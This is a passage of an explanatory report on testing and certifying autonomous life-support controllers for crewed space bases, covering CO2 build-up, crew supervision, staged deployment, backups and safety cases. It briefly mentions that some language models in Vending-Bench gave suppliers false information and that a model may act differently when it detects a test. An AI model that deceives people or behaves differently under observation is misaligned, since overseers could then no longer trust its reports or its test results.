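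- The level starts at 2.3 mmHg, the bottom of the range that Evans (2025), in *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight*, describes as typical of the International Space Station.
- The air is at 22°C and mixes evenly, and no plants, leaks or backup equipment remove any of the gas.
- The crew has 1,550 cubic metres of air (BioSim's default cabin), 155 cubic metres (a tenth of that) or 50 cubic metres (a small shelter they might retreat to after a puncture). The last two are illustrations.

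By the ideal gas law, a kilogram of carbon dioxide in V cubic metres adds about 418/V mmHg. Six people produce 0.26 kilograms an hour, so the time in hours to reach a level p is

t = V(p − 2.3)/(418 × 0.26) ≈ V(p − 2.3)/109

The table applies this to four levels. One of them, 7.6 mmHg, is the threshold for impaired thinking given in *ARIA*, a proposal for an AI assistant that would help crews on Mars manage life support.

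| Level | 1,550 m³ | 155 m³ | 50 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg: NASA's limit for a one-hour average | 10 hours | 1 hour | 19 minutes |
| 4.5 mmHg: astronauts have reported fatigue, poor sleep and nausea above this | 31 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 7.6 mmHg: *ARIA*'s threshold for impaired thinking | 3 days | 7.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 14.9 mmHg: the level reached on Apollo 13 | 7.5 days | 18 hours | 5.8 hours |

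A carbon dioxide level above 3 mmHg is not an emergency. NASA lowered the limit from a range of 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg, partly because 19 of 49 astronauts reported headaches on the space station. Older tables of limits are a poor guide, because NASA has since deleted carbon dioxide from its *Spacecraft Maximum Allowable Concentrations for Airborne Contaminants* and now manages it by its expected effects on health and performance.

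If the level started at 5.3 mmHg, which Evans gives as the top of the station's typical range, the 155-cubic-metre cabin with a crew aboard would reach 7.6 mmHg in about three hours instead of nearly eight.

The crew's activity also matters. By NASA's figures, someone exercising hard produces about 11 times as much carbon dioxide as someone asleep. A sleeping crew therefore has more time to respond to a failure, but may sleep through it. Suppose carbon dioxide removal stops in the 155-cubic-metre cabin just as all six people go to bed, and the alarm fails too. When they wake eight hours later, possibly with headaches, carbon dioxide is at about 5.8 mmHg, and they have two and a half hours left before it reaches 7.6 mmHg.

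Much of the available time can pass before even a working alarm sounds. If the alarm in the 50-cubic-metre shelter waited for the one-hour average carbon dioxide level to pass 3 mmHg, it would sound after 48 minutes, when the actual level was already 4.0 mmHg. A reply from Earth could take another 40 minutes. The assumption of evenly mixed air is also optimistic. NASA notes that carbon dioxide can vary locally in ways that fixed sensors miss. If the failure that stopped the removal system also stopped the fans, the wall sensor might show a lower level than the crew were breathing.

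Carbon dioxide might also affect the people who have to fix the problem. NASA cites three studies that found no clear harm to thinking at the levels usual in spacecraft and submarines, including one at 3.8 mmHg. In *Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance*, Beard (2020) concluded that raised levels could make it harder for a crew to respond to an emergency without help, but acknowledged that the effects of higher concentrations are not well established. Planners should therefore be cautious about counting all the hours in the table's lower rows as useful working time.

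Carbon dioxide builds up slowly compared with some other dangers. A 2007 task force on space station safety found that most safety problems left time to switch to another system, make repairs or live on reserves until the next supply flight (reported in Satellite Today, 2007). The exceptions were uncontrolled fire, toxic spills, a collision with a visiting vehicle and a debris strike that let out much of the air. A base on Mars would face the same emergencies, and its next supply flight might be years away.

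### Repairs by the crew

Apollo 13 is the best-known case of people surviving a life-support failure that their equipment could not handle. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970, and three astronauts had to live for four days in a lander supplied for two people for two days. Carbon dioxide rose to 14.9 mmHg because the lander had too few filters. The main spacecraft's spare filters were the wrong shape, so engineers on the ground worked out how to adapt them with plastic bags, tape and a suit hose. After the crew adapted the filters, the level fell to 1 mmHg.

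A planner limited to procedures written before the flight would not have come up with that repair, but neither did the astronauts, who received instructions from Earth with hardly any delay. Their survival is good evidence of what a crew can do when supported by a large team of experts. A crew on Mars could still get help with a problem that took 18 hours to become serious, but would have to deal with a fire alone.

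Less dramatic repairs are common. According to *International Space Station (ISS) Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly (CDRA) On-Orbit Performance* (2004), the American equipment that removes carbon dioxide on the station developed problems after its launch in February 2001, and restoring it took several modifications and maintenance jobs in orbit. The system was secondary to a Russian one at the time, so the repairs could take longer than the air in a single cabin would have allowed.

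Records of past missions give some idea of n, the number of dangerous faults. NASA (2022) counted 362 anomalies in the reports on Apollo 7 through 17. Of these, 35 needed urgent diagnosis, or about three per flight. The space station has averaged 1.7 such incidents a year. Its early record was worse. Beard cites a count of events that could have led to the loss of the crew or the mission. It found one every two months in the station's first two years, and about a third were time-critical.

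A new base would probably resemble the station in its first two years more than in its later ones. At that early rate, a 500-day mission would have about eight such events, two or three of them time-critical. If the time-critical events were the only threat, and each was fatal when mishandled, the crew and automation together could mishandle no more than one in 270 to keep the risk of disaster at one percent. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to see them handle about 800 realistic emergencies without a failure.

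### Supervising a system that rarely fails

The repairs above depend on people who know what is going on and have kept up their skills. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines both. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator then loses skill through lack of practice. The operator also has to watch for rare faults, but people are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens.

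The station has averaged 1.7 urgent incidents a year, or about one every seven months, so crews would rarely get practice handling them. At that rate, a crew on a 500-day mission would deal with two or three, perhaps with different people on duty each time. If engineers made the automation ten times more reliable, the crew would probably see none, and might be much less prepared if one did occur.

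In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was there to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at a phone shortly before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention and Uber's failure to supervise its drivers and guard against complacency. Many hours without an incident had given her little reason to expect one. Any estimate of the car's safety that assumed she would catch its mistakes would have been far too optimistic.

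A safeguard can also fail because nobody hears the alarm. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2002) describes a later arrangement in the same Houston water laboratory where 3T had run for months. When the software detected a fault, it paged the engineer on call, and if that engineer did not respond, it reassigned the job to a backup. The whole group shared one pager. Its battery had failed by the time the first fault occurred, at about 5:30 one morning, and neither engineer learned of the fault until they got to work and logged in.

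The laboratory nominally had two people ready to respond, but both depended on the same battery. The team gave everyone a pager and added email as a second channel. They also noticed that people had come to rely so heavily on automatic paging that nobody telephoned the engineers directly.

### Experiments on sharing work with software

These cases show that supervision can fail, but not how often. The most relevant experiments measured how people work with PRIDE, the procedure software that CASE also used.

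TRACLabs' *Habitat Automation* describes four simulated space missions in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston. The missions took place over eight months, and each lasted two weeks with a crew of four. The crews used PRIDE to control simulated equipment for carbon dioxide removal, thermal control and power, the same three kinds of system as in CASE's demonstration. Sometimes the crews carried out every step of a procedure themselves, and sometimes the software did some of the steps.

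Schreckenghost, Billman and Milam presented a study of sixteen people at a workshop in 2015. Partial automation left the participants free to do other tasks at the same time. They made few errors in either case, but they made fewer with automation. TRACLabs' summary gives no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The sample was also small, and TRACLabs has an interest in the outcome because it develops PRIDE. The result is still encouraging for routine work, which is most of what a crew would do with such a system.

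The 2023 experiment by Schreckenghost and colleagues looked more closely at awareness. Twenty-seven people worked in a simulated planetary habitat in three ways: performing every action themselves, sharing the actions with the software, or supervising while the software did everything. During the work, the researchers asked them questions about the state of the habitat and measured how quickly and accurately they answered.

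Participants rated their workload highest when they did everything and lowest when they supervised. The researchers had expected automation to make people less aware of the situation, but found no significant difference in participants' answers. This is weak evidence against Bainbridge's worry. Even if all 27 people tried all three ways of working, an experiment of that size would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. It also tested people who had recently started supervising, whereas the safety driver in Tempe had been doing it for months.

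Preferences were clearer, since 93 percent wanted some automation and 56 percent chose shared work, although supervising was easier. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because people who still do part of a job keep some practice at it. But preferences don't measure safety. A better test would be an experiment that ended with an unexpected failure after several weeks of supervision.

### When human approval prevents harm

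CASE asks people to agree to a plan before it acts. *ARIA* would combine conventional fault detection with a language model that suggests ranked courses of action in ordinary language. Here too, a person must confirm what the model writes before it can operate equipment.

Approval is most useful when people have information that the software lacks. In the HabSim scenario described earlier, an interior door closes to seal off the punctured half of the base. If the base is empty, this is clearly right. On an occupied base, someone might be in the punctured half, and an astronaut who had just seen her go in could stop the door from closing. The automation could check with a sensor, but only if the designers had thought of the problem.

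In the same example, if everyone is safe and the air is escaping quickly, waiting for someone to find the right screen before closing the door could kill the whole crew. Designers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which actions the software may take alone. Starting a backup carbon dioxide scrubber is easy to reverse and seldom hurts anyone, so it should not need permission. Venting a tank or shutting down the power is riskier and should require it. Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers, because a system that does nothing without approval would have waited all night for the engineers with the dead pager.

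The crew could also develop a habit of approving plans, though more slowly. If an agent asks for approval ten times a day on a 500-day mission, and one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the crew will see 5,000 plans, five of them dangerous. A careful reviewer might catch 90 percent of the dangerous plans but also reject 2 percent of the good ones. She would then reject about 100 good plans and four or five dangerous ones. Since more than 95 percent of her objections would be wrong, she might reasonably begin to trust the agent's judgement over her own. If she then caught only 20 percent of dangerous plans, an average of four would get through per mission, instead of one every two missions.

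It would help if the agent asked for approval less often. If it asked about only its 250 riskiest actions, and these included all five dangerous plans, the same careful reviewer would be right in about half of her objections. She would also have more time to read each plan. Testers could measure her performance by planting dangerous plans in drills, which is fault injection applied to people. She would need to catch 29 planted plans in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that she catches at least 90 percent of them.

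A careful reviewer still needs good information. Valves in the station's carbon dioxide equipment sometimes failed because particles built up inside them. *Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly Software Product Improvements* (2004) explains that the control software reported the valves' positions only at certain times, which made such faults hard to trace. An astronaut approving a plan to switch one of those valves might not have known its current position. If her only description of the problem came from the agent that wrote the plan, she could check whether the plan made sense, but not whether the description was true. This is a practical concern because some of the language models in Vending-Bench gave their suppliers false information. A separate display of raw sensor readings would let her check more of the description.

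*ARIA* tests its design on an imagined emergency in which the base has lost contact with Earth. The carbon dioxide equipment deteriorates while an algae tank that also cleans the air becomes too acidic or alkaline. The system finds a response that deals with both problems. Carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg and the algae survive, whereas without the system's help they die before contact resumes.

The case illustrates how the system should work, but it is hypothetical, so no crew or equipment could behave unexpectedly. A peak of 6.4 mmHg is below the paper's threshold for impairment but more than twice NASA's limit, and well into the range where astronauts have reported nausea and fatigue. The argument for the approval rule also has a problem. According to *ARIA*, a tired crew under time pressure would be unlikely to find this response themselves, yet the same crew would have to judge whether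 it was correct. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but it might not be much easier with two linked failures and a living algae culture. An experiment could settle this by asking tired volunteers to judge a mixture of sound and subtly wrong proposals.

### Simulated crews

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried simulating the crew as well. *Lunar base agent-based modeling* (Vera, Berea and Kennedy, 2026) simulates four astronauts on a three-month mission, two at a lunar base and two on a station orbiting the Moon. In an agent-based model, each person is a separate unit with its own traits, and the results come from many small interactions between these units.

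Each astronaut has one of four personality types and randomly chosen skills between 0 and 1. Two astronauts working together complete a task if

[Sᵢ(1 − Eᵢ) + Sⱼ(1 − Eⱼ)] × T

is greater than the task's difficulty. S is each person's skill, E is a penalty for low morale and tension, and T represents experience. Working with an incompatible colleague lowers a person's morale by 0.05 and raises tension by the same amount, while a compatible colleague has the opposite effect.

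The researchers simulated the mission 10,000 times and compared the averages with data from real groups. They used questionnaires from two Antarctic expeditions in the 1990s for morale and tension, and a study of people tending the EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica for workload.

| Average | Simulated crews | Real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Morale or emotional state (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
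| Tension (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.26 and 0.45 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 60.4 | 60.0 |

The close match for workload is no evidence that the model is right, because Vera and colleagues rescaled the simulated scores to fit the greenhouse data. The other studies they considered had averages from 42 to 66, and they could have fitted the model to any of them. Morale and tension are fairer comparisons, but two expeditions are a weak test. The simulated tension falls between the two expeditions' averages, but these are so far apart that many models would produce a value between them.

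In the model, when one astronaut dies late in the mission, average tension falls by 45 percent and the crew completes only 4 percent fewer tasks. When unexpected problems become more common, tension falls by 27 percent and workload by 7 percent. Real crews are unlikely to be calmer after a death or during a run of breakdowns, which suggests that the model should not be used to predict how people behave in an emergency.

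The simulated crews also completed only about 20 percent of their scheduled tasks. Vera and colleagues attribute this to stress and disruption, but giving the astronauts random skills probably contributed, since space agencies don't choose or train people that way. *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions* reports that eight crews of real people in HERA finished between 20 and 60 percent of the tasks in a preliminary study. That study concerned problem-solving and creative thinking, so the similarity between the figures doesn't support the model.

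*Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using agent-based modeling* (Pena, Chen and Roma, 2025) simulated a 500-day Mars mission to study how different mixes of personalities and roles affect a team. The main difficulty in using this model to test an agent like CASE is that its astronauts have almost nothing to supervise. The only automation is a pair of rovers, and nobody approves a plan or misses an alarm. The model also leaves out the astronauts' bodies and communication delays. A longer simulated mission is useful for studying team composition, but it cannot establish how quickly a real person would notice a stuck valve.

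A much cruder simulated crew could be more useful to testers. It might answer one in ten approval requests late, ignore one in 100, and occasionally move a switch without telling the agent. Testers would use it to find out whether the agent copes with such behavior, so it would not have to predict how often real people behave this way. They would still need data from real people to turn the results into an estimate of risk.

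### Analogue missions

Analogue missions can provide some of that data. HERA crews stay for up to 45 days and put up with lost sleep, noise, vibration and delayed communication. In that time, habits can form, and people find uses for the equipment that its designers did not expect. Researchers can also repeat a mission with several crews. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* describes a study of 16 people on four missions who planned their own working day without help from mission control, much as a crew on Mars would have to.

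The four PRIDE missions, however, lasted only 56 days in total. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be one every 19 days. At the space station's average rate, the chance of an urgent incident in 56 days is only about one in four, so researchers have to create the emergencies themselves.

A volunteer in HERA knows that a carbon dioxide alarm concerns simulated equipment, and this may change how she behaves, just as a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. She may respond faster than she would on Mars because researchers are watching, or more slowly because nothing bad will happen. Either way, it is hard to tell how she would act if frightened. Real danger does not guarantee attention, since the safety driver in Tempe looked away in real traffic, but it does change what people do once they notice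 a problem.

In some tests, the crew actually depends on the system. The four people in Houston in 1997 breathed air that 3T helped to manage. More recently, Matthias Beach spent two weeks sealed inside a habitat at Biosphere 2 in Arizona. UofA Research & Partnerships reports that 144 dwarf pea plants absorbed carbon dioxide for the first week. The carbon dioxide level rose after he harvested them. This changed the air he was breathing, although he was on Earth and could be let out.

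Researchers could also test the combined effects of tiredness, habit and carbon dioxide without putting anyone in serious danger. They could raise the carbon dioxide in a sealed habitat to a level that volunteers have already tolerated safely, wait until the crew had gone several weeks without a fault, and then give them a broken scrubber to repair and a plausible but wrong plan from the agent. But no responsible experiment could reproduce the fear of dying.

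## From simulation to a crewed mission in stages

Simulations, ground tests and experiments with volunteers each leave out something a crew on a real base would face. Engineers can partly make up for this by giving an autonomous system control gradually. Each stage exposes the system to new conditions, while people keep a way to take over or escape if something goes wrong.

### Six stages

The table shows one possible sequence for the controller of a planetary base.

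| Stage | New evidence | What it still cannot show | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length simulation | Whether the software can run for a whole mission, including faults injected late | Wear, and anything else the simulator omits | Memory, files or stores are on course to run out before the mission ends |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | How the software copes with real sensors, valves and delays | Conditions at the actual site | The equipment and the simulator disagree by more than the agreed margin |
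| Shadow mode | What the system would decide, given live data | Where its own decisions would lead over time | It recommends something dangerous and nobody can explain why |
| Uncrewed operation | What happens when the equipment obeys it | How it works with people | Controllers on Earth have to rescue it |
| Crewed operation with an independent backup | How a crew uses it, misuses it and responds to its alarms | The rate of very rare disasters | The backup has to step in more often than predicted |
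| Wider authority | How it handles jobs the crew used to do | Whether it is ready for any further jobs | The crew fail a drill in running the base by hand |

Nobody's life depends on the controller until the fifth stage. The early stages are also the cheapest to repeat, so faults found in later stages should be added to the early tests. For example, the Houston engineers learned from real equipment that a corrupted network packet could leave pumps running. Testers can then inject such packets into every simulated run.

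The last column is useful only if the team agrees on it before the stage begins and then follows it. Some of Starliner's thrusters failed on both of its uncrewed flights, yet the next flight carried two astronauts, and thrusters failed again.

### Shadow mode on the way to an asteroid

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data while its decisions are recorded but not carried out. AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly its control system, Solo, this way before giving it command of a spacecraft. The company promises that a later mission, Autonomy-1, will do all its work after separation "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

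The shadow-mode flight is to take place on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft. Aerospace America reported in June 2026 that AstroForge had finished assembling it, about 15 months after losing its first spacecraft. DeepSpace-2 will launch with IM-3, a Moon lander built by Intuitive Machines, then swing around the Moon and travel for three to nine months to an asteroid. AstroForge's page *DeepSpace-2* gives a launch date in late 2026, but Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in October that IM-3 had slipped into 2027. Intuitive Machines' chief executive was aiming for March or April, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

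This leaves little time between the two flights. If DeepSpace-2 launches in April, its flight will end between July 2027 and January 2028, and AstroForge wants to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027. The company may have to hand over control before the shadow-mode flight ends, which is when faults that build up slowly would be most likely to appear. Even after nine months without a mistake, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about one failure every three months. That rate may be acceptable for a cheap spacecraft with nobody on board.

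Shadow mode also can't show how the effects of an agent's decisions accumulate, however long it runs. Suppose an agent would run a base's oxygen generator for ten minutes less each day than the human controllers do. The difference is harmless on any one day, and a reviewer might not count it as a mistake, but over 500 days it adds up to 83 hours of lost production. In shadow mode the agent never faces this shortage, because the controllers' schedule keeps refilling the tanks. Testers could feed the agent's decisions into a simulator running beside the real base to see their long-term effects, but the results would depend on how accurate the simulator is.

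Reviewers also have to judge the disagreements between the agent and the controllers. If the agent makes 20 recommendations a day for six months and differs from the controllers on 2 percent of them, there will be about 73 disagreements. The agent will sometimes be right, and treating the controllers' choice as the correct answer would hide that.

### Control with nobody aboard

The next step is to let the system control the equipment while no one depends on the result. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) did this with a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. Its engineers sent up a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that controlled the satellite's orientation without human help within a single orbit. An orbit at that height takes about an hour and a half, so the test was even shorter than the CASE run. But the network was turning a real satellite, so any error in the engineers'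 model of the satellite could have shown up in its motion.

Failures at this stage are expensive, but nobody dies. NASA expected some landers to fail when it began its programme of commercial Moon deliveries, and Foust reports that only one of the first four missions fully succeeded. Two landers toppled over, and a propulsion fault prevented another from attempting a landing. NASA now wants a better record because it is counting on these landers to supply a base.

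A Mars base could have an unusually long uncrewed stage. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, and the trip takes seven to nine months. If an agency sent the base one opportunity ahead of its crew, the controller could run it for 17 to 19 months before anyone left Earth. That is slightly longer than the 500-day mission, and the run would use the real equipment on Mars. It could reveal faults like the Boeing 787's counter overflow while there was still time to keep the crew on Earth.

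An empty base is easier to run than an occupied one, but engineers could make the test harder. Six people breathe out about 6.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, and a pump could supply the scrubbers with the same amount from the Martian atmosphere, which is mostly carbon dioxide. The engineers could also leave doors open, switch equipment off without notifying the controller and reply late to its requests. However, the equipment would already have run for about 26 months when the crew arrived, so the base would need enough spare parts for that period as well as for the crew's stay.

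### Safety pilots and driverless cars

When people first come aboard, they need protection that does not depend on the new system. The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, is an example. In August 2020, an AI program won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off. DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

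The programme's 21 test flights in that period were a large step from simulation, but they provided little evidence about reliability. Even if none of the flights had needed a safety pilot, the chance of needing one could still be as high as 13 percent per flight. The engineers also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same program.

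The safety pilots had an easier job than a base crew would have, because they watched closely only for a short flight and expected trouble. A crew cannot do that for 500 days, since people are bad at supervising systems that rarely fail. A base therefore needs a backup that works while everyone is asleep.

Waymo has gone further, moving from cars with a trained person at the wheel to cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas.

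The result is impressive and comes from actual service rather than a test track, but it calls for caution. The researchers work for the company, the comparison depends on how they adjusted the human crash data, and the figure for serious injuries is based on few crashes. The distance driven is also only about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

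A base's engineers can copy one part of Waymo's approach, even without a similar fleet, by widening the system's authority one area at a time. The system might first control lighting and battery charging, then temperature, and only later the air supply.

Distance from home can also increase in stages. *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA plans to use its Artemis III mission in 2027 to test docking with Moon landers in Earth orbit. If something goes wrong, the astronauts can get home much sooner from Earth orbit than from the Moon. The first crew to rely on a base controller should likewise be somewhere they can leave, such as a sealed habitat on Earth.

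### What NASA requires before people fly

NASA approves crewed systems through a process called human-rating, set out in NPR 8705.2. In December 2023 it moved the technical rules, unchanged, into a separate standard. NASA (2023) defines a human-rated system as one that meets human needs, makes good use of human abilities, controls hazards well enough and can bring the crew back safely from an emergency. The agency's head must certify a spacecraft before its first crewed flight. The certificate covers only the missions described in it, so approval for a month on the Moon would not extend to 500 days on Mars.

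The basic rule of failure tolerance is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which NASA defines to include a death or permanent disability. Designers may not count emergency equipment such as breathing masks or fire extinguishers towards meeting this rule, because a fire, for example, can overwhelm an extinguisher. The system must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when something else has already failed.

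NASA allows exceptions where a second copy is impractical, as with the wall of a pressurised cabin. Designers must then control the hazard in other ways, such as large safety margins, accelerated life tests and "fleet leader" testing, in which one unit builds up use ahead of the rest. Fleet leader testing would suit a base well. If engineers kept an identical base running on Earth 100 days ahead of the crew's, a counter that overflowed on day 248 would stop the Earth copy when the crew was only on day 148.

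NASA accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never do anything hazardous, so it requires the spacecraft to have some way to limit the harm if the software does. NASA's software handbook identifies 14 requirements in the standard that apply specifically to software. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2023) adds that a programme must demonstrate, as far as possible, that the crew can recover the system after a failure. CASE in 2018 would have struggled to meet this requirement, because its planner could not resume after a crash.

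Crew members must be able to override high-level automation whenever switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. For steering a spacecraft, NASA does not count choosing among options offered by the automatic guidance as manual control. If the same principle were applied to a base, approving or rejecting CASE's plans would not be enough, and the crew would need switches that operate the carbon dioxide scrubber with CASE turned off.

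But the crew cannot be the only protection. The functions that keep people alive have to work without help from Earth, and under NASA's handbook, software teams should also plan for an absent or incapacitated crew. During launch, the automation must start an abort by itself when it detects an approaching catastrophe, because there is no time to ask for approval.

The standard sets no minimum number of test hours. A programme must show, with a stated degree of certainty, that the risk to the crew is below a limit NASA has chosen. Data from ground and flight tests support the risk calculation. NASA warns that the calculated risk cannot by itself show that a system is safe, because it depends on assumptions.

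### A test programme for a controller like CASE

Suppose engineers have added checkpointing to CASE, tested it in simulation and now want to prepare it for a 500-day mission. They build 20 rigs, each with a copy of the controller connected to real life-support equipment, and run them for a year, for a total of about 175,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs, dividing three by the total hours gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. This is far lower than the bound from four hours, but still about 20 times the target rate of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

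Running the rigs for another 19 years or so would close the gap. A backup is quicker. It could be a small controller with fixed rules that does nothing except keep the air breathable, the pressure steady and the temperature safe. The rate of disasters is then

λ × r

where λ is the controller's rate of dangerous failures and r is the chance that the backup also fails when the controller does.

The engineers test the backup by calling on it 299 times. If it works every time, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands. If the two systems fail independently, r is also below 0.01 and the combined rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This upper limit is about a fifth of the target rate and corresponds to a 0.2 percent chance of disaster over the mission.

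Each of the two limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their product can be as low as about 90 percent. Raising the confidence in each limit to 97.5 percent fixes this. The same results then give a combined rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, which still meets the target with 95 percent confidence overall.

If one rig failed dangerously during the year and the engineers left the controller unchanged, the upper bound on λ would rise by about 60 percent, but the product would still be under the target. The engineers would want to fix the fault, though, which would change the controller.

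A bigger problem is that twenty rigs running for 365 days would not test days 366 to 500 of the mission. Fifteen rigs running for 500 days would cover the whole mission and produce slightly more hours, 180,000. This would take four and a half months longer but need five fewer rigs, and it seems clearly better. The engineers should also start the rigs in different states and give them different faults.

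### Two systems failing together

The backup's contribution depends almost entirely on whether it fails independently of the main system. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of one program did not fail independently. Students at two American universities had worked separately from the same specification to produce 27 versions. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

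Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Each version was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more failed together. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Different programmers, without copying from each other, had made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

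The table applies this to the base, using the limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ from the 20 rigs.

| Assumption about the backup | Highest combined rate per hour | Chance of disaster in 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently, once in 100 demands | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| Fails with the controller ten times as often as that | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Always fails when the controller does | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 19% |

A tenfold increase would therefore put the base at twice the permitted risk. The factor of ten comes from one set of student programs that all did the same job, so it may not hold for other systems. A backup with a simpler job and its own sensors should share fewer mistakes with the main controller, while a second copy of the same program would share all of them. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, because both misjudged how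 it would move.

Giving two systems different software does not protect against the failure of a part they both need. NASA's standard gives the example of backup systems that have different designs but all get their power through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. On a base, the two systems might share a carbon dioxide sensor, a network switch or the astronaut who maintains them. They could also share an error in the specification, such as a value for safe pressure that is too low.

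Engineers can avoid some of the uncertainty by measuring r directly, starting the backup's trials from the situations a failed controller leaves behind, with valves half open, old sensor readings and a drained battery. If the controller fails no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the backup is allowed to fail in up to about one in 20 of those situations. Sixty trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the backup is within that limit, without assuming that it fails independently of the controller.

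This is a better test than 299 trials that begin with everything else working normally. But a controller with no failures in 175,000 hours provides no examples to copy, so the engineers would have to create the situations by fault injection, and they might leave out the one that matters.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

By this point the engineers have results from simulators, rigs, backups and crews, and none of them is enough alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, which here could be that the controller and its backup leave at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe during 500 days at a particular site. The engineers then divide this into smaller claims that they can support separately:

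- The controller fails dangerously no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, as the rigs indicate.
- The backup keeps the crew alive in at least 19 out of 20 of those failures, as its trials indicate.
- The rigs met the same conditions as the base will, which engineers can check during the uncrewed stage.
- The engineers would have noticed any dangerous failure, because they set pass criteria beforehand and independent reviewers examined the logs.
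- The software on the base is the same version that ran in the rigs.

This layout lets a reader see which claims have little behind them. The first two have numbers attached and tend to attract the most attention. The third and fourth are matters of judgement, and if either is false, the numbers mean very little. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims, her confidence that all of them are true could be as low as 75 percent.

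Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the case shared that assumption and were looking for support for it.

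One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. It might ask why all the rigs used the same type of pump, or whether the reviewers had ever found a fault planted in the logs. The safety case should also list later events that would invalidate it, such as two alarms from the backup in one month, so that it remains useful after the crew arrive.

### What an update does to earlier tests

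The fifth claim in that safety case fails as soon as someone changes the software. Under the strictest rule, the count of test hours then restarts at zero. If the developers released a new version every month and tested each one on 20 rigs throughout its month, no version would have more than about 14,600 test hours. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. With an independent backup that fails once in 100 demands, the risk over 500 days could be as high as 2.4 percent, more than twice the target.

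Small changes have caused serious failures, so the strict rule covers even a corrected label on a screen. Engineers' confidence in an update is of little use unless it is very high. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that would kill the crew. Ten updates during the mission would use up the entire 1 percent allowance, even if the original software was perfect.

Engineers can keep more of their evidence by separating the planner from the backup. If the planner changes often but the backup never does, most of the backup's trials still count. Some do not, because a new planner may fail in new ways and leave the backup in situations the trials did not cover. For the two to be separate, the planner must also be unable to change the backup.

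Replacing the language model inside an agent is the hardest change to test. After an ordinary correction, a programmer can list the lines that changed and test whatever depends on them. A new model has different weights throughout, and nobody can tell from reading them which behaviour has changed. A model that is better on average may still be worse at one thing, such as following a safety rule it read weeks earlier. It would be sensible to treat the new version as a new controller and start again from the first stage. For the same reason, a base should carry its own fixed copy of the model, so that a supplier on Earth cannot change it during the mission.

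Refusing all updates would also be a mistake, because the crew would have to live with every fault that engineers discovered after launch. As a compromise, the new version can run in shadow mode alongside the old one on the base for some weeks, while on Earth it has full control of a copy of the base. The crew switch to the new version only if both tests go well, and they keep the old one ready to restore.

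### How much risk a crew may accept

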